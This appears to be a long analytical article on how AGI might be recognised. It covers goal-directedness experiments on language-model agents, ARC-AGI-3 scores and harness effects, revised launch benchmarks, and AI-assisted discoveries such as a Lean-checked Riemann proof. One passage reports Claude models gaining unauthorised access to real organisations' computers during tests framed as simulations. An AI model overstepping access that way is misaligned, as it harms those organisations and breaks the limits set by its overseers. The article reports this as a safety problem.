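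Most models did not make full use of their abilities. They all took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, and may have made nearly full use of their abilities. GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly when that was all it had to do, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan.

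Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four main tasks, so the score probably reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the researchers used only one simulated world, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. A model might also have skipped work to serve another goal. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model trained this way might avoid taking twenty measurements.

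For someone trying to recognise AGI, the result is mainly a warning about false negatives. A model may have every skill a long task requires and still perform poorly because it doesn't use them. A high score shows that a model applies itself to a goal, not that it has a broad range of skills.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how a model responds to something that resembles a goal but has no value. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target square on a fully visible map. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts. Three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the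 target and one of them contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

Psychologists use a similar method to tell goals from habits. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they make the food worthless to it, for example by letting it eat its fill. A rat that keeps pressing is probably acting out of habit. By that standard, GPT-OSS-20B was mostly pursuing the target but also had a habit of collecting keys. It may have picked up this habit from descriptions of games in which keys are always useful.

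Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. The map helps to interpret mistakes, since someone who goes left because they wrongly believe the exit is there is still pursuing the exit. A purely behavioural test would count the same move as a failure to pursue the goal.

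### Persistence, assigned goals and goals of one's own

Persistence is the easiest part of goal pursuit to see and to build. Everitt and colleagues measured it with a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed at a certain height, leaving the model to rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models' willingness to rebuild roughly matched their goal-directedness on the other tasks. But the researchers also noticed that weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block again and again, so counting attempts can't show whether a model is determined or caught in a loop.

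The psychologist William James suggested a better sign in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet, and if we put a card in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also moves towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he looks for a way over or around it. His ability to reach the same end by different means suggests intelligence. The more varied the obstacles he can get past, the better the evidence of general ability, especially if nobody could have prepared him for them.

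Finding an unexpected route to a goal doesn't show that the goal is the system's own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during security tests that testers had told them were simulations. According to Kagi News (2026), experts cited by Reuters did not take such incidents as a sign that machines were developing a will of their own. The models had pursued assigned tasks much too forcefully, which is a serious safety problem but weak evidence about where their goals come from.

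A goal of one's own is hard to define. A reasonable requirement is that the system adopts a goal that neither its instructions nor its training specified, because of something it has learned, and can give it up for a good reason. Requiring a goal with no outside cause would be too strict, since people don't choose to be hungry and get many of their ambitions from parents and teachers. Nor is it enough that the prompt doesn't mention the goal, because training can instil one, as with the preference for short answers. The physicist David Deutsch puts the ability to choose one's own motivations at the centre of general intelligence.

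An observer could easily mistake a means for an end. If a system looks for money to fund an assigned project, someone who doesn't know about the project may think it wants to be rich. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when a system can affect its final goal only through some intermediate step, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the goal. To tell the two apart, testers would have to provide the final goal another way, such as by paying for the project themselves, and see whether the system still looks for money.

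There is little evidence so far that AI systems set their own goals. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for agency, which they define as a combination of autonomy, complex goals and generality, as "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence, which came from few studies or narrow experiments, not how likely agency is. Newer systems may well differ. The alchemy game of Molinaro and colleagues comes closer to directly testing whether systems set their own goals, since players chose which potions to work on. The ARC-AGI-3 games test whether a system can discover a goal that the designers left unstated.

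A system might also have general intelligence and no goals of its own, just as a retired mathematician can still prove theorems after she stops trying to. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any goals, but they set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence. An observer can get around this by giving the system a goal. An assistant that does nothing until someone speaks to it, and then does whatever they ask in any field as well as an expert, would meet most definitions of AGI. An observer who looked only for goals the assistant had chosen itself would fail to recognise it as AGI.

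## Can unfamiliar games test exploration and goal-finding together?

Everitt and colleagues' block-building test gave each model its goal in advance. Outside a laboratory, people often have to work out what to aim for while learning how their surroundings work. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of video games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests both abilities at once, because the games come with no explanation of the rules or how to win.

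### From puzzles to games

The games grew out of François Chollet's view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Two people may type equally fast even though one learned in a month and the other in three years. A typing test doesn't measure that difference unless it takes their practice into account. Earlier knowledge also matters. A pianist, for example, learns the organ quickly because she can already play a keyboard. A fair test of learning therefore needs tasks that nobody has practised and that require only what everyone already knows.

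Chollet's first test of this kind, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to recolour the largest shape. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. According to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models made little progress until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

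Developers can take a shortcut on these puzzles by getting a model to invent and solve millions of similar ones, checking the solutions automatically, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. A test puzzle is then no longer really new to the model, even if it has never seen that exact one. ARC Prize believes that this happened with both sets, deliberately or by accident. Its evidence includes a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt represented colours as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, but the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers. The model had evidently met such puzzles in training, though this doesn't show how much they helped.

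Even a new puzzle leaves much of how people learn untested, because it presents all the information at once and makes the task clear. In an unfamiliar game, the player has to find information by acting, learn how the game works, identify a goal and plan how to reach it.

### What a player sees

One of the games is called tu93, a name that gives no hint of how to play it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls. Depending on the game, these can include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The grid contains no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go".

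ARC Prize describes tu93 as a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that. She might press a key, see one shape move and guess that she controls it. She then has to discover where the walls are, what happens when she meets a guard and how the patrols move. Nothing changes until she acts, so she can think as long as she likes. The level ends if she reaches a winning position, which is how she learns what the goal was. The first level is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what she has learned.

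ARC Prize tried to prevent players from winning by luck or prior experience. Except in the introductory levels, it aimed for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The collection has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 reserved for ARC Prize's competition.

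### How the scoring works

For each level that a system completes, the score is

S = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a human needed and a is the number the system needed. The technical report gives the example of a human who needs 10 actions and a system that needs 100. The ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the system scores 1 per cent. A system that needs 20 actions scores 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive.

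The human figure comes from people playing the game for the first time. ARC Prize ranks those who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the third of four. A system that does better than this person has its ratio capped at 1.15, so one lucky level can't dominate the result. The report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows a score of 132 per cent, although its text gives the maximum as 115. The discrepancy has little effect because a game's total can't exceed the share of levels completed, weighted towards later levels. In a five-level game, a system that completes the first four levels perfectly and fails the last gets 67 per cent.

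A score of 100 per cent is above what an average participant would get, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. Someone who finished every level but used 40 per cent more actions than the baseline would score only 51 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. Treating any score well below 100 per cent as a sign of less than human ability would therefore misjudge many of the humans.

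The formula counts only actions in the game, so a system can reason for hours between moves without lowering its score. It also leaves out how much training the system had beforehand and how much the run cost. The best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $18,817 for 55 games, about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, which is only part of what "efficient learning" could mean.

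### From below one per cent to a full score

ARC Prize held a preview competition in July and August 2025 and based the final scores on three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58 per cent with a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71 per cent by building a map of the screens it had seen and the moves between them. Both methods searched widely, hoping to find a solution. When the full collection of games appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. The games were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but language models showed no advantage over much simpler programs.

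Poor reasoning at first seemed to explain the low scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1 per cent, and found three recurring kinds of mistake. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Yet the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and scored 92.5 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

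OpenAI suspected that ARC Prize's harness was lowering its model's score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. The often-repeated claim that OpenAI tripled its score refers to this comparison, not to the official 7.8 per cent, which came from the semi-private games.

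In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and passes on only the notes the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

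Other models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model, and its score for GPT-6 matches the adapter result. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, lists the later scores separately for each harness. Its adapter scores agree with ARC Prize's list, which gives some reason to trust its scores for the standard harness too.

| Model | Date of release or listing (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
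|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, the best systems now score too high for the test to tell them apart. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so a gap of one or two points may be chance. With the standard harness, models' scores still differ widely.

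Astra also learned the games with little experience. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even a system that solved the games to need much more exploration than a person. Instead, the leading models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people once they understood it.

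Astra's notes partly show how it managed this. In one game it controlled several mechanisms that could lengthen, shorten and rotate, and it invented a shorthand for planning their moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra run code. Astra wrote a maze solver for tu93, then programs for combat and patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. A person would have had to do all this mentally, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined work of the model and its tools.

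### Did the harness hide the ability or supply it?

Astra's 37-point gap could mean that the standard harness kept Astra from using an ability it had, or that the adapter supplied an ability Astra lacked.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 supports the first explanation. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out the game again each time, which no human tester had to do. The adapter contains no information about the games, and the score rose when ARC Prize let the model keep its reasoning, as one would expect if losing it had hidden a real ability.

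Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

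An odd result in ARC Prize's figures supports the same conclusion. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort but 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which this harness keeps. But with reasoning off, the adapter raised the score to 96.7 per cent, even though there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. If there was little, much of that gain must have come from better handling of the long record of moves.

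Other harnesses show how much outside help can contribute. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3 with the official harness and 38.3 with OpenAI's settings. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues replayed it with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the figure somewhat. The model still had to discover the rules, but people had chosen how it would investigate, and finding a good method is much of what the games are supposed to test.

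Help of this kind may not carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards AGI.

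A competition entry illustrates the danger of a false positive. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a compressed open-source model that ran on one graphics card and scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It tested guesses with short bursts of moves and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. No single component explained the result. The score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's with the standard harness, although the two systems didn't necessarily play the same games. It would be strange to conclude that the compressed model has more general intelligence, because it had a system built around it for this competition and Astra did not.

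OpenAI's adapter is much less specialised than Schema or Frieder's system. It gives a model memory but no instructions to form hypotheses or write programs. Memory alone doesn't ensure a high score, since GPT-5.6 reached only 38.3 per cent with similar settings. The standard harness therefore probably failed to capture a good deal of ability, and 62.7 per cent understates how well Astra can learn such games.

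The standard score is still informative, because Astra could write notes to itself, and a model that knew exactly what to record might have lost little when its reasoning disappeared. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to take such notes, and Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 suggests that some models already do this better than others. But a person might take notes badly and still have general intelligence. Testers could measure how hard it is to play this way by having people play in relays, with a new player for each move who sees only the previous players' notes and the record of moves. If human scores fell as sharply as Astra's, the low scores would reflect the difficulty of the harness more than any weakness in the models.

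The comparison has to use the same harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6's 7.8. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. TNW also objects that OpenAI sells a model, whereas an assembled system earned the top score. This objection is less convincing, because any developer can use the adapter's features and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products.

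### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Other numbers in the announcement changed after it appeared on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported the changes for Fortune the next day, and TNW lists several from the archived copies that Forlini compared:

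- The rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2 to 2 per cent, then back to 4.2.
- The score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics test FrontierMath fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent, then rose to 83.
- GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a security test, went from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI didn't sell, and the company said it was looking into restoring the lower one.

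Some changes helped competitors. For example, Anthropic's models received two higher scores on a health test. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often move in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what they changed. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more critical, and use the word "benchmaxxing" for repeating a test under different conditions until the score improves.

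The ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed, from 98.6 per cent in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to above 99.9 per cent in the published announcement. OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a slightly better one, since ARC Prize's table shows that Astra scored 98.6 per cent with maximum reasoning and 99.9 per cent two settings lower. The change hardly affects our picture of how well Astra did, because every adapter run scored above 96 per cent. The changes to the other figures matter more, because ARC Prize ran the game tests itself, whereas readers had to rely on OpenAI for its internal measure of how often Astra made things up.

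### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it still held this view in September. The test is designed around tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. A low score on a fair test shows a gap between people and machines, but a full score shows only that this test no longer detects one. Machines may still fall short of people in abilities that the games don't require.

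The games' rules are fixed and involve no chance, so a system never has to recognise noise that it can't learn to predict. Each game lasts about twenty minutes at most, and there is nobody to ask for information. The games also require no understanding of language, law or medicine. ARC Prize excluded such knowledge to compare learning fairly, but most definitions of AGI include it.

Even the goal-finding is limited. The official prompt includes "Your goal is to win", so the system has to discover what the designers count as winning, but not decide whether winning is worthwhile. By contrast, a scientist choosing a problem gets no signal that she has chosen the right one. The single score also combines exploration, understanding and planning, so a low result doesn't show which failed.

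Training might also explain some of the success. Developers could generate thousands of similar games and train on them, as ARC Prize believes they did with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize tries to guard against this by making the private games different from the public ones and requiring companies not to keep data from the tests. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, but this gap is harder to interpret because ARC Prize's technical report says the semi-private games are harder, while its current testing policy says the public ones are.

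Astra's game scores rose sharply, but TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its broad intelligence index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra made up far fewer answers on a knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, though it got worse at some others. These results count against treating the jump in game scores as an equal jump in general ability. They don't refute Chollet's idea, since many conventional tests measure skills that a system already has, and a faster learner needn't start with more of them.

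ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization", but ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The evidence of generalization is strong within a narrow format. Astra entered dozens of unfamiliar games, found out how they worked and what counted as winning, and usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. However, every game had a solution that someone had designed in advance, and ARC Prize is now developing ARC-AGI-4 to test whether systems can invent something new.

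## Would a major scientific discovery settle it?

An open problem in science, unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, has no known solution that a machine could have memorised. Several prominent people have therefore proposed a major discovery as a test of AGI. AI systems have since made some major discoveries, so we can check how well the test works.

### Deutsch's case against examinations

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks general intelligence is the ability to create explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he gives the example of early humans learning to light a fire. A child sees an adult cut a groove in some wood and put dry kindling in it. To do the same with other wood on another day, the child has to guess what the groove and the kindling are for.

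Most first guesses are wrong, so the child also needs a way to criticise them. Deutsch takes this picture of conjecture and criticism from the philosopher Karl Popper, and argues that Bayesian updating isn't enough because it can only use evidence to shift probability among explanations that someone has already thought of.

Deutsch also thinks a general intelligence chooses its own problems. A chess program looks for a win because its programmers have excluded everything else. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent a new game. In his view, objectives are ideas like any others, and a thinker creates and revises them.

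If that is right, an examiner can't write down in advance what an AGI's correct output would be. Deutsch doubts that the Turing test solves this problem, because it needs a judge who can already think and can recognise that ability in others. He also sees no reason to assume that a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps the judge unsure. Jones and Bergen's results support him, since a few lines of prompt telling GPT-4.5 to act like a shy young person doubled its score.

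Disobedience, which he considers essential to thinking, is even harder to test for, because a pupil who disobeys when the syllabus requires it is following instructions. He imagines a school that teaches disobedience as a compulsory subject, perhaps with extra credit for pupils who don't turn up, and tests it at the end of term.

The paradox arises only when a tester asks for disobedience. A teacher can still notice a pupil who refuses an order for a good reason, and Deutsch expects we will know an AGI when we see one. But a single refusal is weak evidence of AGI, because developers train chatbots to refuse some requests.

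### Altman's test and Hassabis's test

Deutsch has nevertheless accepted one test. On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin, where his host put Deutsch on the line from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you*. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Asked whether that would convince him, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

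The explanation seems to matter to Deutsch at least as much as the theory. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", because human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". His answer to Altman is therefore consistent with his objection to exams. Nobody can write a marking scheme for quantum gravity, but people could examine what the model did and judge whether it had good reasons.

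A language model can produce a story whether or not it is true. If someone asks why it chose quantum gravity, it can repeat the reasons physicists have given for choosing it. Testers would therefore need a record of what the model did before anyone asked, including the problems it tried and dropped. Altman's test also became harder to run when newspapers reported the conversation, because GPT-8 may well learn from its training data that solving quantum gravity is how a model would show general intelligence.

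In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggests training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it can find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he says.

Physicists could mark this test quickly because they know the answer. They could check, for instance, whether the system's theory accounts for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory doesn't explain. The test also separates discovery from memory, as long as nothing written after 1911 gets into the training data. That is difficult to guarantee because later editions of old books can have new prefaces and notes. A failure would be hard to interpret, because a system trained only on old texts would have far less to learn from than a modern model.

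The result would also depend on the instructions. Einstein saw for himself that Newton's gravity didn't fit his earlier theory of relativity. A tester who asks the system for a new theory of gravity has already found this problem for it. Hassabis says in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* that he has always wanted an AGI to invent its own conjectures, "not just prove existing ones", and asks whether a system that plays Go like a world champion could have invented Go. He also expects an AGI to perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, which a test in one branch of physics can't establish.

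### Who did what in the discoveries of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are below any given number. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one on 20 November 2026, after working on it with the company's model Claude.

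Alpöge chose the problem, which had attracted him since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He also supplied the starting point. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to a setting where they might prove the hypothesis.

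Then Claude "far outpaced" him. At one point the argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand links. Alpöge expects this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians, and he describes tens of similar moments.

GPT-6 Astra had a similar role in a result about the Standard Model, the theory that describes the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists often replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, called a lattice, so they can calculate with a theory, but for decades they had trouble doing this for the Standard Model. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at UC Santa Barbara and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, supplied a strategy and that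 Astra led the detailed work on the proof. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

People gave less help with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released together in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports 377 results, while Williams reports 706. Most of the 377 came from a single prompt. A single prompt can include a hint, but not the repeated guidance that Alpöge gave.

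Riemann posed his own question, and physicists had long been stuck on Craig's. In both cases a person also chose the first approach. The October results show that a model can often find the approach by itself, but VentureBeat concludes that human researchers set the agenda. None of this would satisfy Hassabis, who says in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* that solving a conjecture isn't enough and AI needs to come up with groundbreaking new ones.

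The proofs do count against one of Deutsch's claims. He wrote that developers who want an AGI will have to stop training a program to meet a testable objective, because such training narrows what the program can think about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Riemann proof and expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". If he is right about the methods, such training can lead to ideas that leave an expert in awe, even if it doesn't teach a system to choose its own problems.

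Testers could measure how much a person's idea contributed by giving the same problem to fresh copies of the model, some with the idea and some without. If only the copies with the idea succeeded, the person had supplied something the model couldn't yet find on its own.

### A paper on quantum gravity

Five days after the Riemann proof, an 83-page paper appeared on the subject of Altman's test. Its only author is Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and he credits GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements. He proposes a quantum version of general relativity for empty space. He claims it gives finite results for the creation of gravitons (the hypothetical particles of gravity), recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation and reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,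 shared the paper, and journalists asked in headlines whether Astra had found a theory of everything.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory, thought it fell far short. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but objects to the whole approach, canonical quantisation, which starts from a classical theory and replaces quantities such as position with mathematical operators. Unlike ordinary numbers, operators can give different results when multiplied in a different order, so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories, and the chosen one is not guaranteed to reproduce general relativity on large scales. The original version of this programme stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim finds that the paper solves none of its big problems.

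He proposes three quick checks for any theory of quantum gravity:

- The theory should give the right entropy for a black hole by counting its possible microscopic states. Chandrasekaran uses an older method that doesn't count them, and a proof on which the result depends assumes what it sets out to show.
- The physics should not depend on how we label points in space and time, a property called diffeomorphism invariance. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom, without showing that any theory satisfies all his axioms.
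- The theory should reduce to general relativity where quantum effects are negligible. The argument for this relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to canonical quantisation and compare the paper with them. They listed 21, and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail of their work, and he has his own theory to promote. But his three checks are specific enough for other physicists to repeat.

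The failure is weak evidence about Astra's skill at calculation. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes a test of 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each about a day's work for a leading expert. At first Astra seemed to have solved nearly 90 per cent. When the testers showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

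Suvrat Raju, who organised the test, thinks physicists have run out of well-defined calculations hard enough to challenge the models. They can still ask the models about open research, he told Kagan-Kans, "but that's not an evaluation". Altman's test has the same weakness. Nobody has the answer to quantum gravity, so the examiners would have to do research themselves to judge a model's answer.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a theory

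Nobody had to take Anthropic's word for the Riemann proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on the basis of four checks:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
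2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

These checks would give the same result whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A proof in ordinary prose offers much less protection against error. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

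Physics has nothing like Lean, as Oppenheim points out. A computer could check that a theory's predictions follow from its axioms, but not that nature obeys those axioms. For that, physicists need experiments, and the effects of quantum gravity are probably far too small for today's instruments. Until they can run those experiments, they have to rely on partial checks like Oppenheim's, which take expertise to apply. If a company announces that GPT-8 has solved quantum gravity, most of the people who share the news won't be able to judge the claim.

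However, Lean only prevents a false positive about the theorem. It can't show who had the ideas or whether the system can do anything besides mathematics. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The Riemann proof does show breadth within mathematics. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

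An AI system that produced a correct theory of quantum gravity would show extraordinary ability in physics. To infer general intelligence, we would also need to see it do well in unrelated fields, including some where no program can check its answers and prompt it to try again.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems as a benchmark for AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and the other medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Tao had linked the two in a March interview, which Williams quotes, explaining that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics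 or a new link between areas that seemed unrelated.

The Riemann proof solved the problem but at first gave mathematicians little understanding. It had no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three results announced that day. But mathematicians soon began to digest it. Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and readable explanations are starting to appear.

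The medallists were defending mathematics, which people could fail to understand even if the machine understood it perfectly. To recognise AGI, though, we need to know whether the system understands its own proof. Testers could ask it to explain the central idea, shorten the argument and predict which other problems the idea will solve. They could then check those predictions.

People judging a discovery shouldn't rely on the model's explanation alone. In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and released a written proof and a proof in Lean. According to Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs don't correspond. The Lean proof is still valid, but someone who read the written version to find out how it works would be misled. If a model solved quantum gravity, its account of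 how it did so could be misleading in the same way.

### How many people would pass?

Hardly anyone could pass these tests. Most people never prove a new theorem, and only a handful of the physicists working in 1911 were looking for a new theory of gravity. If we required a great discovery before calling a system generally intelligent, we would have to deny general intelligence to nearly everyone. Buckner calls this mistake "anthropofabulation".

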